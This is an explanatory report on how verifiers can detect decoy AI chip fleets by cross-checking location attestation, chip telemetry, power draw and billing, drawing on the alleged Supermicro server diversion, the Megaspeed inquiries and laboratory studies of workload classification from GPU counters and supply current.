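# Detecting decoy AI chip fleets by checking utilization, power and billing records

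## What a decoy chip fleet is and what a location check leaves open

A decoy chip fleet is a set of registered AI accelerators, or of objects passed off as accelerators, that passes a location or inventory check but does no real work. An accelerator, or chip for short, is a processor built for AI computing, such as Nvidia's H100. The United States bars Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips without a licence, but a chip sold lawfully in one country can still end up in another through resellers, shell companies or rented cloud capacity (Infobae, *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar*, 2026).

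Lawmakers and chip makers have responded mostly by asking where the chips are. A location check tests where a chip is, usually by timing how long a signed reply takes to reach servers at known places. A pass shows only that a reply signed with the chip's cryptographic key came from roughly the right place at the moment of the test. It does not show whether the chip ran anything that day, or anything useful to anyone, and the operator (the party that runs the chips) may have reasons to hide this. The verifier (a regulator, a chip maker or a treaty inspectorate) then needs other records that should agree with each other: the chips' own readings, the operator's account of its work, the site's electricity and cooling, and the invoices and revenue.

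### Registries, attestation and timed replies

A registry lists chips by serial number, with each chip's owner and assigned site. A manufacturer can start one from its sales and shipping records, and owners then have to report every resale and move. Verifiers mainly use the registry to find out how many chips should be at a site. If 900 chips respond to a check and the registry assigns 1,000 to that site, the verifier knows that 100 did not respond. But the entries depend on what manufacturers and owners report, and a serial number on a label is easy to copy.

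Attestation ties the entry to a physical chip through a statement about the chip's identity or state, which the chip signs with a private key. The manufacturer puts this key in the chip during production and can vouch for the matching public key. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it together with measurements of its firmware, and the verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with expected values. A recorded reply fails because the number is new, and another chip fails because it has a different key, provided nobody can extract the original key. A pass means that a genuine chip with known firmware replied. It doesn't show what work the chip is doing, if any, and signing uses a negligible part of an accelerator's capacity.

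The time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server gets a reply *t* milliseconds after sending a message, the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 26 milliseconds to exchange a message with a server in Singapore, and no operator can shorten that. Congestion and detours lengthen the delay, so the chip may be much closer than the limit, but it can't be farther. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

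The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects such checks to be accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A third of a millisecond of unexplained delay corresponds to about the same distance. That accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from Johor Bahru across the strait, or one data centre from its neighbour.

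### Three kinds of decoy

The crudest decoy is a non-working replica shown to inspectors. An inspector who only counts racks and reads labels may accept it as real. US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that smugglers had used replica servers in this way, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Replicas hide the diversion of real machines by keeping the room looking full. A replica is cheap, but it contains no key and so cannot produce an attestation, which makes it useless to an operator whose verifier demands a live signed reply from every registered chip. An operator that has not moved any hardware has no need for replicas.

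Real chips left idle are much harder to detect as decoys, because their serial numbers match, their signatures are valid and their replies come from the right place. They cannot hide their own diversion, since they are still at the declared site, but they could hide purchases beyond real need. A company might obtain 10,000 chips by claiming customers it does not have, then keep the surplus in place until it can resell the chips or ship them elsewhere. Idle chips could also cover for work moved to an undeclared site, with the operator claiming that a training run took place on the registered fleet when it took place on unregistered chips somewhere else.

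That alibi is expensive. The operator has paid for genuine accelerators that earn nothing and lose value as newer generations arrive. An operator with paying customers and nothing to conceal would rent the chips out. One that faces no limit on what it may buy, and no questions about where its work runs, has no use for an idle fleet either. (Idleness alone is weak evidence of deceit, of course: a new cluster may be waiting for a power connection or for its first tenant.)

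A synthetic load is computation run only to make chips look busy. It can hide the same surplus purchases and relocated work as an idle fleet, even from a verifier who also checks whether the chips are in use. The chips draw current and give off heat, and their readings may be accurate. The operator pays for electricity as well as for chips that do no useful work, and the electricity money would be wasted if verifiers checked only location.

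A synthetic load would also be a waste for an operator that could fill the same chips with ordinary customers, because genuine work brings in money and leaves more convincing records. Such an operator could put its customers on the registered chips, declare their work truthfully and run its secret project at an undeclared site. The registered chips would then not be a decoy, and checks there would find nothing wrong. So a synthetic load makes most sense for an operator that lacks real demand, or that needs to explain a particular piece of work that the registered chips never did.

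How much each decoy matters depends on the rule the verifier enforces. Export controls restrict where particular chips end up, so replicas are the direct threat, and a fleet of idle chips matters mainly as a stockpile that the operator might move elsewhere later. An agreement that limited computation itself would make a decoy fleet more valuable as an alibi, because the operator would need a lawful explanation for results it obtained on hidden chips.

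Remote access raises a common worry that neither location checks nor decoy detection addresses. A chip in Malaysia may do real work for a remote customer whom the rules would not allow to buy it. The chip passes a location check, and it is not a decoy because it is as busy as its records show. Infobae describes the US Commerce Department's new rules on remote access as an attempt to prevent this kind of use.

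### Two questions for the verifier

An operator's declaration is its statement of what work its chips ran. A verifier can ask two questions about it. The decoy question is whether all the declared work ran on the registered chips. The covert-compute question is whether those chips also ran covert compute, which is work the operator did not declare. If *D* is the set of declared jobs and *A* is the set of jobs that actually ran on the registered chips, the declaration passes the first test if *D* ⊆ *A* and the second if *A* ⊆ *D*, so it passes both only if it is accurate.

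Suppose that a site has 1,000 chips. Over 30 days they offer 720,000 chip-hours, and the operator declares jobs that take up 600,000. If only 50,000 chip-hours of those jobs ran, 550,000 are missing and the fleet is mostly a decoy. If 700,000 ran, at least 100,000 were covert. Now suppose that the operator in the decoy case fills the missing 550,000 chip-hours with a synthetic load. The total matches the declaration exactly, and yet most of the declared jobs never ran there. This is why the definition has to compare jobs and not just hours. (Strictly, the filler is itself undeclared computation, so it fails the covert-compute question too, though it is harmless in itself.)

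High power draw is mildly reassuring to a verifier who suspects a decoy, but worrying to one who suspects a hidden training run. An operator with a decoy is tempted to inflate its readings, while an operator with covert compute is tempted to understate them.

Most published research on verifying AI computation addresses the covert-compute question, which is the natural focus if the concern is a large undeclared training run. Its results do not automatically apply to decoy fleets. For example, a method that catches chips drawing more power than their declared job requires would not catch an operator that runs useless computation to draw the expected amount.

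A verifier can check for a decoy fleet by choosing declared jobs at random and asking for evidence that each one ran on the registered chips. This seems easier in one respect than showing that nothing else ran, which requires coverage of every chip at every hour. But the evidence has to tie the work to the registered chips, a link that a decoy fleet lacks. A correct result is not enough, because an undeclared fleet would have produced the same one.

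### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects and signs

The most developed system in current use is Nvidia's. A Reuters story published in The Standard in December 2025, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, described software that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. A company official said the accuracy was comparable to that of other internet-based services, and the feature was to come first to Blackwell chips. That month, Nvidia described the software as an optional fleet management service and said that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

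Nvidia's monitoring product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A small program (the agent) runs on the operator's own servers and streams telemetry, the readings a chip takes of itself, to a cloud service. Nvidia has published the agent's source code and says it only reads data and changes nothing on the machine. The product is meant to help customers find faults and wasted capacity, and they can set alerts for low utilization. It could therefore flag an idle decoy without modification, at least to whoever sees the dashboard.

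Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists serial numbers, firmware versions and network addresses among the facts that describe a machine. The recurring readings include power in watts, temperature, memory in use, traffic between chips and several measures of utilization, the share of a chip's time or capacity that is in use. One measure gives the share of clock cycles in which a processing block has at least one group of threads assigned to it, a condition that is easy to meet. Another gives the share of cycles in which any of the tensor units, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models, is active. A chip could score high on the first and near zero on the second. There is also an energy counter, but it resets whenever someone reloads the driver, so a monthly total requires an unbroken series of readings.

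The list contains no coordinates or reply times. The closest item to either is the machine's public internet address. If the service still uses the timing method that Reuters described, the servers at the other end presumably measure the reply times.

Signatures cover much less than this. Once a day, or on demand, the agent obtains measurements of a chip's firmware and configuration, signed with certificates held on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia's technical description mentions signatures only on these measurements, not on the power or utilization readings, which reach the cloud through software on a machine that the operator controls. This signed check, called attestation, works only on Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the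 H100, but without attestation. A verifier checking a Blackwell fleet may therefore have signed evidence that the chips are genuine but only unsigned evidence that they are busy.

Nvidia first offered the tool and has gradually moved to requiring it. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to enrol to have official Nvidia cloud partner status. Enrolment stayed voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

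On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let these customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a modest number compared with the hundreds of thousands that Nvidia says it runs in its own cloud service. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. These inspections would catch replicas if the inspectors asked each machine for a signed reply, but might miss them if the inspectors only counted boxes.

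Much of the requirement is still unclear. Infobae reported that nobody outside the company knew when it would start, which chip generations it would cover or what would happen to a provider that refused, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no disclosed penalty or enforcement procedure. The choice of generations matters because Hopper chips would enter the system without signed integrity checks. The announcement mentions only identity and location. The same software already carries the readings relevant to detecting decoy fleets, but Nvidia has not presented them as something for auditors to examine.

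### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, also focuses on where chips are. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a congressional press release, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to implement location verification for advanced AI chips, require manufacturers to report credible information about possible diversion, and order a study of further safeguards against misuse and theft. These provisions set a goal but do not specify a technique or a standard of proof, and none of them covers what a chip does once it is in the right place.

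The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances had improved sharply. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence act, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence act, as it has every year for half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said the aim was to tag every exported chip "so we can tell what country it goes to". An idle fleet of genuine chips in an approved country would fully meet that aim.

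## Cases of fake or missing hardware behind valid records

In the best-documented decoy case, US prosecutors allege that servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds machines around Nvidia chips, went to China while non-working replicas took their place in a Southeast Asian buyer's warehouses. Such replicas are a much cruder decoy than an idle fleet of genuine chips. In a different kind of case, several governments are trying to find out where the chips of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, have gone. In another, a rental network found that people had registered chips they did not own.

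### The Supermicro indictment

The indictment, filed in Manhattan on 17 March 2026 and unsealed two days later, charges three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York asks readers to treat every fact in the indictment as an allegation.

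Servers allegedly reached China through a Southeast Asian buyer that the indictment calls only "Company-1". According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Company-1 ordered the servers as if for its own use and received them through Taiwan. It then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in about three weeks in April and May 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* that the buyer was a Thai company and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware.

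The prosecutors' announcements give no total for the real servers. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, which is only a plausible round figure, $2.5 billion buys about 6,250 of them. That would fit the "thousands" of replicas that prosecutors allege, but it is much higher than the "hundreds of servers" an FBI official mentions in the Justice Department's announcement. The New York prosecutors' version of the same quotation has "significant quantities" instead.

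Supermicro's sales records seem to have raised the first suspicion. Company-1 became one of its largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in a single quarter, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*. As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a reading of the indictment, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

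Prosecutors allege that replicas filled a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. According to Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, they also allege that Sun supplied photos and videos of staged servers to a compliance auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1. If that is true, the quality of the replicas hardly mattered, because the auditor never saw them in person.

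Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the US Commerce Department came to check that the servers were still where they should be. Beforehand, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly moving labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the replicas. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as summarised in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. In their announcements, prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, but don't say whether it worked or where the stickers came from. According to some press accounts, the brokers took them from the real servers. The serial numbers presumably matched Supermicro's sales records, since relabelling would otherwise have had little point.

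Liaw and Sun both initially pleaded not guilty, and Liaw was released on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that Liaw's trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The move came after his lawyer disclosed at a hearing on 10 June that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defence.

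On 8 October 2026 Sun changed his plea to guilty, admitting that he conspired to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction charge was not among those announced in March. He pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, noted that Liaw still denied the charges and that Chang had not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes the core of the story considerably more credible than an indictment alone would. It does not settle what Liaw or Chang did, and no trial has yet tested the evidence about the replicas.

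Supermicro has also investigated itself twice. In August 2026 it announced that its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) describes an earlier inquiry in 2024, when the alleged scheme was already under way. A board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company knew of any diversion. It is not public whether any of the 11 involved Company-1, but reviewing paperwork would have been a poor test anyway, since the defendants allegedly forged it.

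Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was also investigating Supermicro over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The ministry complained of limited cooperation, and Supermicro replied that it had been responsive.

### Which checks would have caught the replicas

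A demand for live signed replies would have exposed the alleged replicas immediately, since they could not have signed anything. If every server in the warehouse was a dummy, the inspector needed to switch on only one. If the operator had hidden replicas among real machines at a rate of one in ten, the inspector would have had to test 22 randomly chosen servers for a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. The inspector, not the host, has to choose which servers to test.

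The indictment covers servers with B200, H100 and H200 chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could have supplied signed checks only for the B200, which belongs to the Blackwell generation. An inspector could still have tested the H100 and H200 servers by starting them up and running a calculation on them. That test gives weaker evidence of a chip's identity, but it is enough to expose a fake server that does not turn on.

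Power and telemetry checks would have revealed little here. Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers, and stored servers aren't expected to draw current, report their temperature or finish jobs. An electricity meter at the warehouse could have read close to zero without contradicting the declaration, and Company-1 would have had the same excuse if asked for completed work.

But the excuse is itself strange, because few honest companies buy $2.5 billion worth of fast-ageing hardware and leave it packed. If the verifier had asked how Company-1 planned to earn its money back, the company would have needed customers to name, and Supermicro could have tried to contact them. The verifier could also have checked the alleged leases against the building's power supply. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 6,250 of them need more than 60 megawatts before cooling. Very few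 buildings have a connection that large, and the landlord or the electricity company could have confirmed whether this one did.

None of this helps if the person running the check is in on the deception. Supermicro's compliance staff had the right suspicion and started the right procedure, and insiders allegedly undid both. Signed replies have an advantage here that is easy to overlook: they can go straight to a verifier in another country, so a bribed auditor on site has nothing to sign off. (The insiders could still have argued for accepting the storage excuse, which would have switched the check off altogether.)

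### Megaspeed

Megaspeed reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia AI chips between June 2024 and February 2026 (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*). The chips allegedly went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia to serve Chinese customers, but US authorities allege that the company diverted chips to China.

Only a full count of the chips in the data centres, compared with the sellers' shipping records, can distinguish between these allegations. The count should match what Megaspeed bought if the chips only serve Chinese customers remotely, and fall short if some of them moved to China.

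Megaspeed has not published a complete inventory of its chips. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired a US law firm to make one and to assess its compliance with export rules. It did not disclose how many chips it owned, which models they were or what US inspectors had examined, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The company denies any illicit trade and says inspections by US officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no wrongdoing.

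Those inspections could have been accurate and still missed a diversion, because an inspector needs outside records to know how many chips a data centre should have. The law firm's inventory has the same weakness if it starts from Megaspeed's own asset register, since diverted chips may have been removed from it. Shipping records from Nvidia and the server makers would be a much better starting point, and the inventory could then check for a signed reply from each chip listed.

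Measuring electricity use would help somewhat. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $4.8 billion buys 120,000 chips. At full load, each chip and its share of the server would draw about 1.3 kilowatts, for a total of around 156 megawatts before cooling. If a third of the chips were missing, the sites could not draw more than about 104 megawatts. But a low reading could also mean that the chips are present and idle. Telemetry would help only if it came from every purchased chip, because the verifier can't learn anything about missing chips from accurate readings of the ones still there.

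Revenue is also ambiguous because Megaspeed could report healthy income from renting its remaining chips to real customers even if others were gone. A verifier would have to compare income with the number of chips bought, and even that could mislead, because an operator might record money from a resale as rent. In the remote-access scenario, power, telemetry, completed work and revenue would all look right, so the verifier would need to know who the customers were.

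Customs records might show whether the chips left Malaysia, and the Malaysian trade ministry is working with the customs department to find out. But Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export advanced US chips only in July 2025, about a year after Megaspeed's reported purchases began, so no such permits exist for earlier shipments. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country. His trade minister said on 10 November that the ministry lacked evidence of legal violations and so had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The ministry later clarified that it had cleared neither company.

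Nvidia's regional sales figures don't show where its chips end up either. Singapore accounted for about $10.2 billion, or 22%, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties*. Nvidia says customers centralise their invoices there, while the products almost always go elsewhere. US-based customers placed over 99% of the orders, by value, for export-controlled data-centre products billed to Singapore that quarter.

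That leaves at most about $100 million for everyone else, but Megaspeed's reported purchases average nearly $700 million a quarter. Both figures can be right if Megaspeed bought complete servers from manufacturers that Nvidia bills in another country, or if it bought little that summer. Either way, the invoice address doesn't help locate one company's chips.

By October 2025 news outlets were reporting that the United States was investigating Megaspeed. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his country's investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The blacklisting is an administrative decision, not a court finding or a count of chips. Nobody has yet publicly accounted for the hardware, but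 that does not prove the fleet was a decoy.

In a separate case in Singapore, prosecutors say that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, bought 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The companies allegedly had reason to believe that the servers were linked to criminal activity by Aperia. The figure is for servers sold and doesn't establish where any of them are today.

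### Rental networks that pay for connected chips

Some networks rent out chips that belong to many separate owners and reward those owners for keeping their chips connected. The rewards depend on which chips the network registers as connected, and adding a fake entry costs almost nothing, so people have a reason to invent chips even if they have no interest in export controls. In April 2024, one such network, io.net, had fake GPUs (the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) among its registered devices, and it then introduced a test of whether devices could really compute. That was more than two years ago, so the episode doesn't show how well the network screens its devices now.

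The weak point in any such network is self-reporting. If software on the owner's machine identifies the device, the owner controls what it reports. Unsigned telemetry in a data centre has the same weakness.

A computing test is harder to pass. The network sends a problem that the claimed chip can solve in a known time and rejects devices that answer late or wrongly. This catches fake entries with no hardware behind them, and also real chips of a cheaper model if the deadline is tight enough to distinguish the models.

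Whether a pass shows that a device has its own genuine chip depends on when the network runs its tests. If a genuine chip takes ten seconds to solve the problem and the network tests each device once an hour, at scattered times, one chip could answer for up to 360 registered devices. If the network tested all 360 at once, passing would take 360 chips. Giving each chip its own key to sign its replies would also prevent one chip from answering for many devices, provided that the signature covers both the answer and the chip's identity.

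Customer revenue would be a good check on a rental network because a customer who paid for an invented chip would notice the first time they tried to use it. But this check misses chips that nobody rents, and a network that pays for availability has to expect many real chips to be idle. Power use would be almost impossible to check because the hardware is spread over private homes and small offices.

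Even the best version of the computing test would show only that the chips exist and can compute, so every chip in an idle decoy fleet would pass. The test problem is also technically a synthetic load, chosen by the verifier rather than the operator.

### Why the known cases are crude ones

None of these cases involves working, registered chips that an operator kept busy with a synthetic load. We can infer little from this, because the public record contains only deceptions that somebody noticed. A camera can film replicas, and missing chips create a mismatch between the seller's records and the buyer's racks, but a genuine chip running useless calculations in the right building leaves neither kind of evidence.

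A simple calculation illustrates how weak the inference is. If ten such fleets existed and current audits had a 5% chance of exposing each one, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would remain undiscovered would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. The 5% is invented, but it doesn't seem too low for a type of decoy that nobody routinely looks for.

Another, more reassuring explanation is that hardly anyone has needed such a fleet. The alleged Supermicro scheme had to satisfy auditors who looked at boxes and labels, so replicas were enough, and paying for thousands of genuine chips and their electricity would have been pointless. Until late 2026, few operators faced a live check from the chip maker. Nvidia's new requirement for cloud companies outside the United States makes replicas much less useful, so anyone who still wants a decoy will have to consider using real chips.

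## Controlled experiments on chip telemetry and supply current

To check whether genuine chips are doing any work, a verifier needs readings that change with the work. Researchers have tested two sources of such readings in the laboratory: counters inside the chip and a probe around its supply cable. They were trying to detect hidden AI training (the covert-compute question) rather than decoys, but some of their results also apply to detecting decoys. One result that counts as a failure in their setting would be a success against an idle fleet.

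### What the usual counters measure

The "GPU utilization" on most dashboards comes from NVML, Nvidia's software library for reading a chip's state. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels (programs running on the chip) were executing, over a period of between a sixth of a second and one second. A kernel of any size counts. An A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, divides its arithmetic among 108 blocks called multiprocessors, so a small kernel that runs continuously on one of them gives a GPU utilization of 100% while the other 107 are idle. Memory utilization is similarly the percentage of time in which the chip was reading or writing its main memory, at any speed.

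Nvidia's *Profiling*, a page of the manual for its data-centre monitoring software, defines finer counters. One is SM activity, which Fleet Intelligence also collects. It measures how much of the time multiprocessors have active threads, averaged over all multiprocessors, so the small kernel would score below 1%. A kernel that occupies a fifth of the multiprocessors all the time scores 20%, as does one that occupies all of them a fifth of the time. Nvidia considers a score of 80% necessary for effective use of the chip but not sufficient, in part because threads count as active even while waiting for data from memory.

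Tensor activity is harder to inflate because it rises only when the chip is multiplying matrices, but anyone can run multiplications whose results nobody needs. Nvidia supplies a test program that does this to check that the counters work. In the manual's example, the program holds an A100's tensor activity at about 93% while performing roughly 250 trillion operations a second. These readings are accurate, even though the load is synthetic.

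Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) comes closer to measuring useful work. It is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic rate that goes into the calculations a model requires. Engineers calculate it from the model's size and the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes per second. A verifier can't read MFU from the chip, so it is only as reliable as the operator's figures. But a claimed MFU implies a power draw, which the verifier could compare with a measured one. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) tests how well MFU predicts power, for use in simulations that have no sensors to read.

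The counters should also agree with each other. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, RWTH Aachen University, 2026) examined four weeks of once-a-minute readings from 208 H100s in ordinary use. Power had a 0.79 correlation with the standard GPU utilization figure, which shows whether anything is running, and a 0.95 correlation with SM utilization, which shows how much of the chip is active. A chip that reports full SM utilization at close to idle power therefore warrants further checking.

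Wassermann and colleagues found that raw values of two of the finer measures differed from those of Nvidia's profiling tool by about 28 and 9 percentage points on average. The chip counts clock cycles, and its clock slows down when the chip is idle, which distorts any average that includes idle time. Correcting for this reduced the differences to about 2 and 1 percentage points. A verifier who skipped the correction could mistake genuine readings from a chip with an irregular schedule for false ones.

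### Errors in the power sensors

Power is the most useful of these readings for detecting decoys because it can also be measured outside the chip. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the built-in sensors of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. They ran a program that switched each chip between high and low power at controlled intervals, and compared the readings with an external meter for the cards in their own laboratory. The error was mostly within ±5% of the true power, or ±35 watts for an H100 drawing 700 watts. Nvidia's documentation at the time listed the error as ±5 watts. It has since changed to ±5%, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

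The sensors on the A100 and H100 also miss three-quarters of the running time, because the "instantaneous" reading is an average over 25 milliseconds that the chip updates only every 100 milliseconds. In one test, the same short program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. When the load repeated in step with the sensor, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%, although Yang and colleagues got this below 5% by adding short pauses that shifted the load relative to the sensor. The H100 also offers a one-second average, which avoids most of the problem. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that researchers who study short programs extend the running times by several orders of magnitude to collect enough readings.

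A decoy fleet has to look busy for weeks, so gaps of a fraction of a second hardly matter. The 5% error matters a little more. In the example of 1,000 chips over 30 days, an error of 5% in the same direction on every chip would equal 36,000 chip-hours at full load. That could hide a modest undeclared job, but it can't make an idle fleet look busy. If the errors vary randomly from chip to chip, most will cancel out across the fleet.

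### Classifying work from nine counters

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how much a verifier could learn from readings that recent Nvidia chips already provide. They read nine counters once a second: GPU and memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference (using a finished model). The other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and 34 runs in which the chip was idle.

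Training leaves traces in these readings because it takes more work than inference. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) should change, and then an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much as just processing it. An operator can spread this extra work over time but can't train without it.

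Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into 30-second windows and summarised each in 166 numbers, such as average power, its variation and how regularly it rises and falls. They fitted a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each case, to separate training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs not used to fit it, and wrongly labelled about 3.1% of the other work as training. At an honest site with 1,000 chips running only inference, that false-alarm rate would produce about 31 flags in any window. A verifier would therefore have to wait for repeated flags on the same chips before acting.

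Knowing how hard a chip is working is not enough to identify its workload. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training set-ups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. The classifier also needs the pattern over time. If a verifier used such a classifier, a decoy's synthetic load would have to reproduce that pattern too.

The study also included 421 runs in which training was disguised, broadly by making it resemble permitted work or mixing it with such work. The classifier caught an average of 92.2% across 20 kinds of disguise when it had not learned from examples of the kind being tested. Its worst results, between 43% and 87%, came against an evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Detection rose to 100% once the classifier had learned from examples of the same disguise, but a verifier would need to have seen that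 disguise already.

On one desktop machine, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, the plug reading rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported, on top of about 76 watts for the rest of the computer. Some disguises made the computer's main processor work so hard that this overhead rose to between 180 and 230 watts, which the chip's counters could not show. The same comparison would expose an idle chip with invented readings, because overstating its power by 300 watts would make the plug reading about 300 watts lower than expected.

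All of these tests used single machines with at most eight Nvidia GPUs. The disguises relied on standard AI software, so an evader who wrote custom code for the chip might do better.

### Three conditions for trusting telemetry

The 98.2% assumes that the readings are genuine, and an operator who controls the machine has every opportunity to change them. Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for relying on telemetry in that situation:

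- The monitoring program must read the counters through a path that the operator cannot tamper with. Otherwise, the operator can return invented values.
- The readings must carry a hardware signature and a fresh number, as attestation does, so that the operator can't substitute another chip's readings or resend an old recording of permitted work.
- The verifier needs proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. An operator might otherwise install one that labels everything as inference.

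Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet the second condition because it signs measurements of a chip's firmware but not its power or utilization readings. Signatures also can't correct readings from an inaccurate sensor. Yang and colleagues mention hobbyists who alter the current-sensing circuit on their graphics cards so that the cards draw more power than they report. A verifier would probably need either seals or inspections to rule out such tampering, or an independent meter.

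Meeting the three conditions would mainly make a decoy more expensive. An operator that can forge readings can leave its chips idle, report that they are busy, and spend almost nothing on electricity. If the readings are trustworthy, the operator has to run a synthetic load and pay for the power. The readings would then be accurate, signed and fresh, but the verifier still could not tell from them whether anyone needed the work.

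### Measuring the supply current from outside

A verifier's own sensor does not depend on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of a single H200. The probe is a coil that responds to the current's magnetic field. It cannot measure the steady part of the current, but it follows rapid changes closely. They sampled it about ten million times a second, while the chip's own power sensor gives about ten new readings a second.

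They made 930 recordings of undisguised work, each five seconds long. These covered 17 freely downloadable models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI loads, including plain matrix multiplication, sorting, copying data and idling. A random forest first decides whether the chip is doing AI work and, if so, whether the work is training or inference. Its answer was right for 97% of the recordings, even though it had never seen the models in question. (Always guessing the most common class would have been right about 55% of the time.)

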